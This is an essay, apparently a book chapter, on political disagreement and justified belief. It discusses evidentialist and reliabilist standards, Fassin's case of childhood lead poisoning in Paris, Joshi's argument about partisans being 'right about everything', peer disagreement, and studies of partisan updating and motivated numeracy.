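Evidentialism judges a belief by what the person's evidence really supports, so, as with reliabilism, believers don't settle for themselves whether their beliefs are justified. The woman who went on trusting the newspaper under its new owner meets this standard, and many philosophers would say the same of an imaginary person whom a demon deceives about everything. We could make the standard stricter than Feldman and Conee do by counting all the evidence a person could easily get, such as yearly crossing counts that Tomás could look up in a minute.

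In *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, Clayton Littlejohn defends a more demanding standard, on which a justified belief has to be true. He reasons that a belief is justified if and only if it breaks none of the rules that govern belief, and that one of these rules is not to believe something unless it is true. He goes further and holds that only knowledge is justified belief, which also excludes beliefs that are true by luck.

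Littlejohn's argument begins with a case of mistaken punishment. Suppose a judge has strong evidence that Agnes committed a crime, sentences her, and later learns that she was innocent. Littlejohn thinks the judge has wronged Agnes, however convincing the evidence was, and so owes her something that other people don't. He also thinks that if someone is justified in believing they are required to do something, they can't be required to do otherwise. If both claims are right, the judge was not justified in believing that Agnes had to be punished. Someone who rejects the second claim can agree that the sentence was wrong and still consider the belief justified.

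The standards give different verdicts on some simple cases:

| Case | Reliable method | Fits the evidence the person has | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader believes the new owner's invented story, which is false | No | Yes | No |
| She believes another invented story, which happens to be true | No | Yes | Yes |
| A reader of an accurate paper believes one of its rare mistakes | Yes | Yes | No |
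| A gambler feels sure of the winning number and is right | No | No | Yes |

Littlejohn's standard implies that two people with incompatible beliefs can never both be justified, since at most one of them is right. This clearly answers the question about Ceuta, but we can't use the standard until we know which side is right, which is what they disagree about. Reliability is more useful during a dispute because we can check how reliable a method has been in other cases.

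### Lead poisoning in Paris

Villanueva discusses a case in which people offered several incompatible explanations of one striking fact. The case comes from Didier Fassin, a French anthropologist who also trained as a doctor. In March 1986 a two-year-old girl arrived at a Paris hospital in a coma. Doctors looked for an infection for about two weeks before they considered lead. Her blood contained 2,630 micrograms of lead per litre, more than ten times the level they then regarded as abnormal. Her father, an immigrant from Mali, said she regularly ate paint at home. *Plumbism reinvented* (Fassin and Naudé 2004) reports that someone had scratched the paint off the wall above her crib to a height of one metre.

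French medical publications reported only ten cases of childhood lead poisoning between 1956 and 1981, but in the 1990s the official figure reached 85,500 children. Almost all of this increase came from a change in how people counted cases. Villanueva explains that experts had lowered the level of lead they considered safe by two thirds, and that researchers had begun to estimate the national total from a sample. Fassin (2024), in *Santé publique*, adds that the cases became milder as their number grew.

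It was harder to explain which children had lead poisoning. A large study from the end of the 1980s found that 99 percent of them were of African origin, most of them from families from south of the Sahara. Fassin and Naudé give a figure of 85 percent for children from sub-Saharan families among severe cases in Paris. Villanueva reports four explanations:

- Biased sample: the researchers found mostly African children because they recruited at clinics that mostly African families used.
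- Poverty: bad living conditions cause lead poisoning, so it must affect the whole working class equally.
- Household objects: the lead came from African families' make-up, their cooking pots or the ink on their Qur'anic tablets.
- Earth-eating: the children ate flakes of paint because of a West African custom of eating soil.

A look at the make-up of the sample ruled out the idea that it was biased in this way. The clinics did serve many African families, but only a quarter of the children in the sample came from sub-Saharan families. If all groups had been at equal risk, that quarter would have had about a quarter of the cases. Suppose instead that it had 85 percent of them, as in the figure for severe cases. Those children's risk would then have been 17 times that of the others:

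(0.85 ÷ 0.25) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.75) = 3.4 ÷ 0.2 = 17

The 99 percent figure also includes families from the rest of Africa, who may have made up much of the sample. But even if 60 percent of the children had been of African origin, they would have had about 60 percent of the cases at equal risk.

Comparing different groups showed that poverty could not fully explain the lead poisoning, since most of the French working class had a far lower rate. The explanation was still partly right, because the lead came from bad housing.

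Investigators also examined the household objects. The pots were the same ones that people used all over France, and nobody could find a systematic link between the illness and the make-up or ink. Volovitch's *Promenade dans « Les mondes de la santé publique »* lists all three objects as false trails. Fassin and Naudé more cautiously call tests of the suspected substances "inconclusive". These results don't rule out that make-up poisoned someone, but they give no reason to think it caused the epidemic.

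The earth-eating explanation needs more care because some of the children did eat paint. Two ethnologists whom the authorities consulted thought the habit reflected African norms that approve of eating clay. Comparisons with other countries counted against this view. An activist doctor quoted by Fassin and Naudé pointed out that the worst-affected children in Britain were Indian and that those in the United States were African American and South East Asian. These groups had run-down housing in common.

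Fassin and Naudé report that American doctors had often blamed lead poisoning on eating soil or other inedible things, which they usually saw as a sign of mental disorder or poor mothering. Villanueva's claim that nobody could connect the American communities with this habit is therefore too strong. The comparison with the American communities shows that lead poisoning can be concentrated in one group without any West African custom, but it doesn't prove that the custom played no part in Paris.

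Ruling out four explanations wasn't enough to establish a fifth, but there was also direct evidence that the lead came from old paint. In two buildings where children had fallen ill, investigators tested 52 people and found high lead levels in four of the seven children and only one of the 45 adults. They suspected the water, but its lead content was normal. Then parents mentioned that their children scratched paint off below the windowsills. The paint contained so much lead that the laboratory staff doubted their own results, so the investigators took more samples and got the same result.

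In *Dépistage et prévention de l'intoxication saturnine des jeunes enfants*, Fabien Squinazi of the city's hygiene laboratory describes a wider comparison from 1987. Seven of 82 children in old or run-down housing had excessive lead levels, compared with none of 48 in recent buildings. (Fassin and Naudé put the second group at 40.) If housing made no difference, all seven cases would fall among the 82 about 4 percent of the time, or 6 percent with the smaller group. This suggests that housing mattered, but the two groups came from different health services and may have differed in other ways.

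Inspecting homes produced better evidence. Squinazi's laboratory tested flaking paint from 231 Paris homes and in 93 percent of cases found lead above the level harmful to swallow. Children tended to be more severely poisoned when there was more lead in the paint, in the dust and on their hands. The dust matters because a child could be poisoned just by playing on the floor, without any habit of eating paint.

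Fassin and Naudé explain why African families lived in these buildings. These families made up most of the latest wave of immigration and had arrived after France closed its borders to immigrants, so many had no residence permit. Employers discriminated against them, and restrictive policies kept most of them out of social housing. They ended up in the worst private housing, where the old lead paint remained. Comparing African and other children in equally run-down flats would have better tested whether housing accounts for the whole difference. But the housing explanation fits the samples from the homes, the low rate in the rest of the working class and the pattern abroad, and none of the other four explanations fits all of them.

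Later public health work identifies the same source. Santé publique France's *Lead poisoning in children* lists dust and flakes of lead paint in older homes first among the sources. *Fighting Lead Poisoning*, a more recent French study, says that vulnerable people in old, substandard housing are still at particular risk.

The investigators could have found the source sooner. In 1953, doctors and epidemiologists in Chicago had traced 21 cases mainly to painted walls, woodwork and windowsills. Fassin and Naudé call the early work in Paris "almost amateurish epidemiology" by people who had not read the American research. Even so, the Paris investigators' methods allowed them to correct their mistakes. They first suspected the water, but gave up the idea after testing it.

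### Grading a narrative claim by claim

Suppose two Parisians in the 1990s had turned these explanations into political narratives. Hélène says that lead poisoning has exploded, that nearly all the victims are African, and that the cause is the customs their parents brought with them. Marc says that slum housing is poisoning the whole working class equally, and that the figures single out Africans only because the sample was biased. We can grade their claims one at a time:

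| Narrator | Claim | Grade | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hélène | Far more children are ill than ten years ago | Unsupported | Checking how the count changed |
| Hélène | Most severe cases in Paris are in African families | Well supported | Checking the sample |
| Hélène | African customs explain this | Poorly supported | Inspecting objects; comparing countries |
| Marc | Old housing is the source of the lead | Well supported | Testing paint and dust |
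| Marc | The whole working class is equally at risk | False | Comparing groups |
| Marc | A biased sample explains the African share | False | Checking the sample |

The two narratives are incompatible, and neither is true as a whole. But Marc is right about where the lead came from, which matters most for protecting children. Fassin and Naudé report that the cultural explanation led many officials to favour teaching parents to change their behaviour over repairing buildings. A city that followed Hélène would have left the paint on the walls, while one that followed Marc might have repaired housing but overlooked the families in the greatest danger.

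Averaging these grades would be a mistake. Mattey describes a related problem that Goldman noticed with sets of rules for forming beliefs. A set may have a high overall success rate despite containing one bad rule, because the good rules make up for it. Goldman therefore requires that no part of the set have too low a success rate. Narratives need a similar safeguard. Hélène could add ten accurate statistics about African families in Paris without making her claim about their customs any better supported. Her narrative depends on that claim, because it puts the blame on the parents.

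The grades apply to the claims, not to Hélène's or Marc's reasons for believing them. They also don't settle whether the state should pay for repairs, which depends partly on values.

Hélène and Marc can each find a real mistake in the other's narrative, and each may take it as proof of their own, even though both narratives could be wrong. Hélène learns nothing about African customs by showing that most working-class children were not at risk, and Marc learns nothing about the sample by showing that the cooking pots were ordinary.

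## What a conflict shows about either side's reasoning

Anyone who compares Hélène's and Marc's narratives can tell, without testing any paint, that at least one of them is false. It is tempting to go further and conclude that at least one of the two reasoned badly. Almagro calls a claim of this kind Irrationality*. As Lynch quotes it, partisans hold narratives that cannot be true at once, so one side must be using "unreliable and negligent epistemic methods". The reasoning has four steps:

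1. The two narratives cannot both be true.
2. So at least one side believes a false narrative.
3. So at least one side used an unreliable method.
4. So at least one side was negligent.

Step 2 follows from step 1, though both sides may be wrong, as Lynch points out. Steps 3 and 4 don't follow.

### From conflict to bad methods

Suppose two news outlets work independently, and each gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions right. They contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is right:

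0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

Out of 100 questions, both outlets are right on 64, both are wrong on 4, and they conflict on 32. One outlet is wrong in each conflict, even though both are reliable.

Conflict is even more likely between narratives because each contains several claims. If two narrators answer the same five questions, each relying on one of these outlets, the chance that they agree on all five is about 15 percent (0.68⁵). The other 85 percent of the time, two people using reliable methods end up with incompatible narratives.

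A conflict is still weak evidence that something is wrong. Suppose we give equal credence to two possibilities, that both outlets are right 80 percent of the time and that one of them is guessing. A guesser contradicts any other source half the time. Our credence that both outlets are reliable should therefore fall from 0.5 to 0.39 after one contradiction, and to about 0.01 after ten contradictions on ten questions.

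Step 4 fails for a different reason. A nurse may use a blood-pressure monitor that passed inspection last month and has since developed a fault. Her readings are unreliable, but she hasn't been negligent. Tomás, who didn't know that his five sources were all copying one press office, may be in the same position if he meets Goldman's conditions for weak justification. People can also use a good method carelessly, as Pablo did when he chose the accurate official count because he liked the logo.

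This matters to Almagro because, according to Lynch, he thinks that accepting Irrationality* means calling the people on one side "bad knowers". He would rather ask who produces divisive narratives and why. But without step 4, he can accept that many people rely on bad methods without blaming them. In his reply, Almagro maintains that polarization does not come from defective epistemic processes in ordinary citizens. That is easier to believe if "processes" means only what goes on in their heads. If it includes the sources they rely on, as it would for Goldberg, then Tomás's process is defective even if he did nothing wrong.

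### Being right about everything

A single conflict shows little, but American partisans disagree about a great many things at once. Hrishikesh Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, argues that this should worry anyone who agrees with their own side on all of them. His examples include abortion, gun control, the minimum wage, illegal immigration and whether the police unfairly target African Americans. The argument goes like this:

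1. Partisans fall into two clusters that give opposite answers to a long list of questions.
2. Many of these questions are unrelated, so an answer to one doesn't commit anyone to an answer to another.
3. A partisan who confidently accepts her side's whole list must think her side is reliable on these questions.
4. Since the other side gives the opposite answers, she must think it is consistently wrong about them, and so does worse than it would by guessing.
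5. It is hard to find a psychologically plausible explanation of how a large group could be consistently wrong about unrelated questions.
6. So it is more likely that neither side is right about everything, and she should moderate her views.

Joshi calls a group that does worse than guessing "anti-reliable". He allows that a group can be anti-reliable, but thinks a partisan who attributes this to her opponents owes an explanation.

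Political opinions do cluster, but only loosely. In one survey of 406 people that Joshi cites, opinions on the minimum wage and on policing had a correlation of 0.44, roughly the same as the correlation between height and weight among male students. Many people therefore have mixed opinions, and the challenge doesn't apply to them. It also matters less for people who hold all their party's views without much confidence.

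Some partisans may reply that their views are related because they all follow from a principle such as helping the worst off. Joshi answers that such a principle settles very little without facts. Someone could accept it and still oppose a higher minimum wage because they think it would cost poor people their jobs. Finding a few principles behind their views doesn't help partisans much either, because if five principles explain nine disagreements, the partisan still has to explain why her opponents are wrong about all five.

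One mistake can produce many wrong answers, as when an engineer planning a moon landing starts with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity. Joshi therefore exempts libertarians, Marxists and others whose views may come from one core principle.

### The effect of looking only at disputes

Joshi compares politics with a difficult physics quiz. Physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, while most other people would guess, so their answers would be scattered. A physicist can therefore dismiss the public as merely unreliable. To dismiss opponents, a partisan seems to have to make the stranger claim that they are somehow drawn to falsehoods.

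But a group can do worse than chance on disputed questions without being drawn to falsehoods at all. Take two independent outlets, one right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. On 100 yes-or-no questions, we would expect:

| | Second outlet right | Second outlet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First outlet right | 72 | 18 |
| First outlet wrong | 8 | 2 |

The two outlets disagree on 26 questions (18 + 8). The second outlet is right on only 8 of those, or 31 percent, even though it is right on 80 of the 100 overall. The first outlet also gives the second's other 72 correct answers, and we miss those when we look only at disputes.

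Suppose a physicist gets 95 percent of the true-or-false questions in the physics quiz right and a layperson guesses. They will disagree on half the questions, and the layperson will be right on only 5 percent of those. So laypeople, too, are anti-reliable where they disagree with experts.

Joshi lists only disputed questions and leaves out the many moral claims that he says both sides accept, such as that causing pain is bad and that breaking promises is usually wrong. He also grants that if one side is reliable and the other merely unreliable, the unreliable side will be anti-reliable on the issues that divide them. He grants this when discussing the reply to his challenge that he considers most promising, which uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these responses mislead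 conservatives, while a conservative could say that liberals miss moral truths because they lack these responses.

This selection effect weakens premise 5, since a partisan doesn't need to explain how her opponents came to have a method that tracks falsehood. It is enough that their method is somewhat worse than her side's. But a small advantage won't justify much confidence. For independent sources, a simple rule gives the odds that the first one is right when the two disagree:

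odds that the first is right in a dispute = odds that the first is right in general ÷ odds that the second is right in general

For the two outlets above, the odds are 9 to 1 divided by 4 to 1, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of about 69 percent. A partisan whose side has this advantage should expect to be right about six of nine disputed questions. If the questions are independent, her chance of being right about all nine is about 4 percent. To expect to be right on 95 percent of disputed questions against opponents who are right 80 percent of the time overall, she would have to think her own side is right almost 99 percent of the time.

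She would also need evidence that her side is the better one, and her opinions on the disputed questions can't be that evidence. Her opponents could do the same calculation in favor of their own side.

The selection effect doesn't explain the clusters either. If her opponents each made their own mistakes, they would be wrong about different things, like the laypeople in the quiz. Their shared list of opinions suggests a common source. Van Doorn's *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) attributes the pattern to people giving more weight to sources on their own side, and so picking up the positions of its leaders. Van Doorn cites the political scientist Matthew Levendusky's finding on cases where people's party and their position on an issue no longer matched. People changed their position to match their party in 53 percent of these cases, and changed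 party in only 28 percent.

Like Levy, van Doorn thinks people who trust their own side may still be trying to get things right. Van Doorn adds that they may expect those who share their values to judge value-laden questions better. This is a fair defence of a voter's motives, but it gives her no reason to treat the number of people who agree with her as strong evidence. If millions of them took their opinions from the same few leaders, their agreement is little better evidence than the agreement of Tomás's five sources.

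Joshi suggests that partisans become less confident and look for the evidence their opponents have seen. He does not recommend that they pick four or five opinions and switch sides on them, which would be no better than guessing. He accepts that two people can both be rational in believing opposite lists if they have seen different evidence. But he worries that a partisan who knows about the clusters has good reason to think her own evidence is one-sided.

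### Growing up elsewhere

People often criticize a belief by pointing to its origins. DiPaolo and Simpson, in *The Origin of Belief*, give the example of telling someone that they wouldn't support the Labour Party if trade unionists hadn't raised them.

The best-known case among philosophers is G. A. Cohen's. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies. He later noticed that, among philosophers of about his age, most of those trained at Oxford accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. The distinction is between sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, but where he studied has nothing to do with whether it is sound.

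A woman in a border town might believe that immigration has harmed the town, and realize that she would probably believe the opposite if she had grown up in a university city. She may feel what Srinivasan calls "genealogical anxiety", the worry that learning where our beliefs came from will undermine them, though Srinivasan adds that it isn't immediately clear why it should. Coliva (2025) writes in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* that philosophers still disagree about how much such discoveries matter.

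Sometimes the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, the woman may believe what she does about her town because she grew up there and watched it change. Her upbringing caused the belief partly by giving her evidence for it.

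The fact that a person would have believed otherwise in different circumstances also proves very little. People raised in a sect that teaches that the earth is flat would probably believe it, but that gives nobody else a reason to doubt that the earth is round.

Joshi adapts a more troubling case from the philosopher Katia Vavova. Participants in an experiment look at statistics on whether pet therapy works. Afterwards they learn that the researchers had primed some of them, and that most of the primed participants came to believe that it works, while most of the others came to believe that it doesn't. Nobody learns which group they were in. If the researchers primed 50 people out of 100, and 45 of those 50 came to believe in pet therapy but only 5 of the others did, then someone who believes in it has a 90 percent chance of having been primed. She should become less confident even if the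 statistics do support pet therapy.

Vavova holds that learning about an irrelevant influence matters when it is evidence that we have made a mistake. Cohen had some evidence of this kind. The two universities had led their students from the same arguments to opposite opinions, so at least one had probably misled its students. Someone who thinks the same arguments can rationally support opposite opinions could reject even this conclusion.

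The woman in the border town is in a different position, because growing up in the city would have given her different evidence as well as a different outlook. How much this should trouble her depends on how good that evidence is. She has little reason to change her mind if people in the city get their ideas about border towns from films, but good reason if they get them from a careful survey of fifty such towns. In the second case, her reason is the survey itself, not the fact that she might have grown up in the city.

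Dorst wants an account on which neither side is irrational, and he explains why with an example from his own life. When he was a teenager, he and his friends used a bench to sneak out of a window, until he forgot it outside and his parents found out. He became studious and moved to a liberal city, while many of his friends stayed in conservative towns. They now disagree about guns, and anyone could have predicted which side each would take. If such predictable changes are irrational, Dorst reasons, then so is his own belief that guns make people less safe, and it would be incoherent to keep the belief while admitting that. He could instead say that his friends' beliefs were irrational and his weren't, but he calls this "special pleading".

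He also allows that he could become less confident about guns, but he says he isn't willing to give up his beliefs. His wish to keep them isn't evidence that they are rational. Thinking that one side has better evidence isn't special pleading if there is independent support for it, such as a record of which side's sources have been right. Even if his formal theory is correct and both he and his friends are rational, he still has to ask whose beliefs are true. If being rational could have led him to either view, his rationality does little to show that the view he holds is right.

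### Disagreeing with an equal

People who might have grown up elsewhere can usually talk to someone who did. Philosophers discuss such encounters as peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone in an equally good position to judge a question, for example because they are equally careful and well informed.

In the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls this the Equal Weight View. It is the leading version of conciliationism, the view that people should move toward the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. Under its Independence principle, a person may discount a peer's opinion only for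 a reason that doesn't come from the disagreement itself. The friend who got $43 may discount the other's answer because the other friend has had too much wine, but not because the answer differs from her own.

Defenders of steadfast views think a person can sometimes reasonably keep her belief when a peer disagrees. Some appeal to permissivism, the view that two peers can disagree even though both have responded rationally to the same evidence. Peter van Inwagen appeals to private evidence, such as an insight a person can't put into words. Richard Feldman replies with a case in which two people look out of the same window, and one seems to see the dean outside while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience with the other, but both should still become less sure.

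Suppose two cousins in Ceuta disagree about whether immigration has raised crime there. One has a credence of 0.8 that it has, and the other has a credence of 0.2. If they are peers, both should move to 0.5 according to the Equal Weight View, but they may be allowed to keep their original credences on a steadfast view.

Two people who disagree may compromise and still end up far from what the evidence supports. Thomas Kelly imagines two peers whose shared evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but who have misread it and arrived at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they get 0.8. Kelly concludes that the original evidence has to count alongside the peers' opinions. He also objects to Independence, the principle that people should judge an opponent's reliability without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. He argues that a person who meets a Holocaust denier should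 be able to use the overwhelming evidence for the Holocaust in judging how far to trust him.

It is also hard to say whether the cousins *are* peers, because few relatives have kept a record of who was right when they disagreed about politics. The clearest examples of peers involve such a record. Two students might know, for instance, that when their homework answers differ, each has been right 40 percent of the time and both have been wrong the rest. A record of past disagreements is more useful than a general record because, as the two outlets showed, sources with fairly similar general records can do very differently where they disagree.

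Without an independent standard, two people who disagree may end up grading each other by their own opinions. Joshi draws on the philosopher Adam Elga to explain how this happens. Abby disagrees with Claire about abortion and wonders whether Claire is her peer. She sets aside her views on abortion but keeps her other views, and by those views Claire is wrong about most other political questions too. If they disagree on 15 of 20 yes-or-no questions, Abby will give Claire 5 out of 20, and Claire will give Abby the same score. Those scores add up to 10, but the true scores must add up to at least 15 because one of them is right on each disputed question, so Abby and Claire can't both have graded correctly.

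Carlson (2020), in *Political Justificationism*, reports that several philosophers think people have less of a duty to conciliate the more widely they disagree. This view has some merit, since someone who rejects nearly everything a person believes may not look like a good judge. But both sides can use the same argument to avoid conciliating, and it works best for this when they disagree about most things. Joshi's challenge, by contrast, is that disagreement across many unrelated issues gives a partisan a reason to doubt her own side's set of positions, whether or not anyone on the other side is her peer. He thinks the pattern of opinion across the population needs explaining.

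Edenberg (2025), in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, advises against applying the literature on peer disagreement to politics too readily. Philosophers usually define peers as people with the same evidence and equal ability, and fellow citizens often don't meet that definition. For example, someone whom the police have repeatedly stopped because of his race knows things about policing that others don't. Edenberg also warns that people tend to see those who share their politics as competent and those who don't as incompetent, so trying to work out who is a peer may only deepen the division.

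Edenberg's main concern is how citizens should treat each other. If we counted a person's objections to a law only when we considered them our epistemic equal, we could end up ignoring most of our opponents. She thinks citizens owe one another respect as free and equal members of a society, whatever they think of one another's reasoning. She leaves it to individuals to decide how a disagreement should affect their own beliefs.

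That is a good reason to keep judgments of peerhood out of decisions about whose voice counts, but a cousin's opinion can still be evidence about crime, even if the cousin isn't an exact equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the point with a comparison to weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but when we can't tell who is heavier, we have to plan much as if they did. Likewise, a person who has no idea whether she or her cousin is the better judge has about as much reason to reconsider as she would if they were equals. Differences in experience can also make an opponent *more* worth listening to. A man whom the police keep stopping may know more about policing than his opponents do, and so not be their peer.

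### Once both sides know

The neighbours with rival newspapers had equal subjective justification for opposite beliefs about burglaries, but neither had seen the other's paper. Suppose they now compare them over the garden fence. Her credence that burglaries rose was 0.9, and she learns that his paper reports that they didn't. If the papers make their mistakes independently, and she had no opinion about burglaries before she read hers, the rule for disputes gives her new credence:

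| How often she thinks his paper is right | Her new credence that burglaries rose |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.97 |

If she thinks his paper is as good as hers, she no longer has good grounds for believing that burglaries rose, and the same is true of his belief that they didn't if he thinks her paper is as good as his. Awareness of a conflict can therefore weaken subjective justification itself, because what a person knows about rival sources is part of their evidence.

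The conflict gives her reason to be less confident only if she has some trust in the rival source. If she has good reason to think his paper is guesswork, her confidence can stay at 0.9. If she has good reason to think it usually reports the opposite of the truth, the conflict should make her more confident.

People often don't know how good the other side's sources are. Suppose she thinks his paper is equally likely to be as accurate as hers or no better than a coin toss. Her credence should then fall to 0.79. She should also raise the chance that his paper is no better than a coin toss from 50 to 74 percent, because a worthless paper would have been more likely than an accurate one to contradict hers. If he starts out equally unsure about her paper, he will reason in the same way. Both neighbours end up less confident about burglaries and more distrustful of each other's newspaper, even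 though both papers may be right nine times out of ten.

Strict defenders of Independence would object to this growing distrust, since it comes from the disagreement itself. But even someone who accepts the distrust can't use it to undo the loss of confidence. Her confidence of 0.79 already reflects the possibility that his paper is worthless, so she can't dismiss the paper and go back to 0.9.

A person who hears about the conflict and ignores it may feel justified, but whether she is depends on which version of the subjective standard we use. We can judge her by the evidence she has, which now includes the rival report. She then fails if she has reason to trust the report and doesn't adjust her belief. If we judge her by her evidence as she understands it, she may pass, provided she sincerely thinks the report is irrelevant. If we judge her by her own standards of reasoning, she fails when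 careful reflection would lead her to take the report seriously.

Partisans who regard the other side as ignorant or dishonest lose little confidence when they learn that it disagrees. Almagro's relatives might have had reasons to distrust the broadcasters he listened to in Granada, such as stories about Ceuta that they knew were wrong, and he might have had similar reasons to distrust theirs. Both sides could then know about the conflict and remain about equally justified from their own points of view. But if each thinks its own sources are more accurate, at least one side is mistaken.

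## What studies show about partisans' reasoning and accuracy

Almagro and his relatives may have distrusted each other's broadcasters because they had caught those broadcasters in errors, or because they disliked what they heard. The two reasons look much alike to an observer. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tried for decades to tell the reasons apart, mostly with American participants, and have also studied whether one side gets more wrong than the other.

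### Moving apart or moving together

The best-known experiment is the 1979 study of the death penalty that Jern and colleagues analysed with Bayes' rule. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one reporting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. After reading details and criticisms of both, supporters said they had moved an average of 1.5 points further in favour on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents said they had moved an average of 1.7 points further against.

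Each group also rated the study that supported its view as better conducted. Supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

Both groups in the experiment at first moved in the direction of the evidence, though by different amounts, even as the experiment became famous as evidence that facts polarize partisans. Before the students saw any details or criticism, they read a card that gave only a study's result. After reading a card that reported deterrence, supporters moved 1.3 points toward the death penalty and opponents moved 0.4 points toward it. After reading a card that reported no deterrence, supporters moved 0.7 points away from it and opponents moved 0.9 points away. The groups diverged once they could read about the studies' methods and find fault with them.

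These figures are also the students' own estimates of how far they had moved. Later researchers asked people for their opinion before and after reading, and found no polarization on average. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that a few people do move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Others start out neutral and end up with a moderate view, which is closer to forming an opinion than to hardening one.

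Another problem is that every student read both studies, so there was no group to compare them with. When researchers repeated the experiment online in 2014, the 118 people who read the mixed evidence reported larger shifts than the Stanford students, of 2.6 points in favour and 3.1 against. But the researchers had also randomly given other participants different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. When they compared these groups, they found that supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. The political scientist Alexander Coppock, who has run many experiments of this kind, thinks information usually moves opposing groups the same way and by similar amounts.

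People who change their beliefs in the same direction can remain almost as far apart as before. Suppose two cousins have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 that immigration has raised crime in their town. Both read a report that they consider twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If both update correctly using Bayes' rule, their credences rise to 0.89 and 0.33.

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to read and watch, so they may seldom meet evidence that would change their minds. In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal rival CNN. By the end of the month, these viewers' beliefs differed from those of a control group of Fox viewers who got no such offer. The differences concerned some matters that CNN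 covered and Fox mostly didn't, such as the lasting effects of COVID-19. The paid viewers were also more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Donald Trump. Most then went back to their old viewing habits, and the effects largely faded. The participants had agreed to take part, so the result may not hold for people who would refuse to watch CNN even if paid. Still, it is evidence that at least some committed partisans can learn from the other side.

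Partisans can also be persuaded by evidence that conflicts with their leader's position. Van Doorn's *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* describes a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues, in which Trump-voting Republicans and Biden-voting Democrats read persuasive messages about a policy. On average, they moved toward the message's position by a similar amount whether or not they also learned that their own leader opposed it. In another experiment that van Doorn cites, partisans moved toward positions taken by the leader of the opposing party.

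### Paying for correct answers

Surveys can exaggerate how much partisans disagree if people don't answer sincerely. In one survey, researchers showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the photograph of Trump's crowd showed more people, although it plainly showed fewer. Van Doorn finds it implausible that the people who gave this answer believed it, and thinks they were expressing support for Trump.

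If partisans answer factual questions to show support for their side rather than to say what they believe, a small reward for accuracy should change their answers. Van Doorn reports that Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions by at least 60 percent, so a gap of 20 percentage points would shrink to 8 or less. Prior and colleagues (2015) found that payments also reduced people's tendency to rate the economy better when their own party holds the presidency.

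This is good evidence that some reported disagreement isn't real, but the payments may do more than make people honest. People paid for correct answers may think harder about the question, or they may give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct, even if they don't believe it. In both cases, the answers they would have given without payment could have been sincere. The studies also cover factual questions with known answers, while a narrative like "immigration threatens our country" has no established answer that researchers could use to decide whom to pay.

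The question of justification therefore concerns only sincere answers, which make up more of the gap that money doesn't close.

### Reading a table of figures

Much of the argument about motivated reasoning concerns one small table. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a version with these made-up figures, to which the last column adds the percentages:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
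|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants have to work out the percentages themselves. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control, so the figures count in its favour. A common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. Marta made the same kind of mistake when she compared numbers of arrests and forgot how many immigrants and locals there were.

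In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave a table like this to about 1,100 Americans. Some read that it showed the effect of a skin cream on a rash, and others the effect of banning concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the headings at random, so that the correct answer favoured gun control for some participants and counted against it for others. Participants who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream version. On the gun control version, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the participants who were best with numbers were also the most polarized.

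This result suggests that education might make political disagreement worse, but most later studies have not reproduced it. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that did not, and three with mixed results. One of the failed replications, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), still found motivated reasoning, but no additional effect of numeracy.

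The original researchers had responded to earlier failed replications by arguing that small convenience samples don't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study. One of the original researchers confirmed beforehand that the sample would be suitable. The team randomly assigned each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval about 5 to 14 points). But more numerate people did better whether or not the correct answer suited their politics, and by almost exactly the same amount in both cases. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was 19 points among the less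 numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

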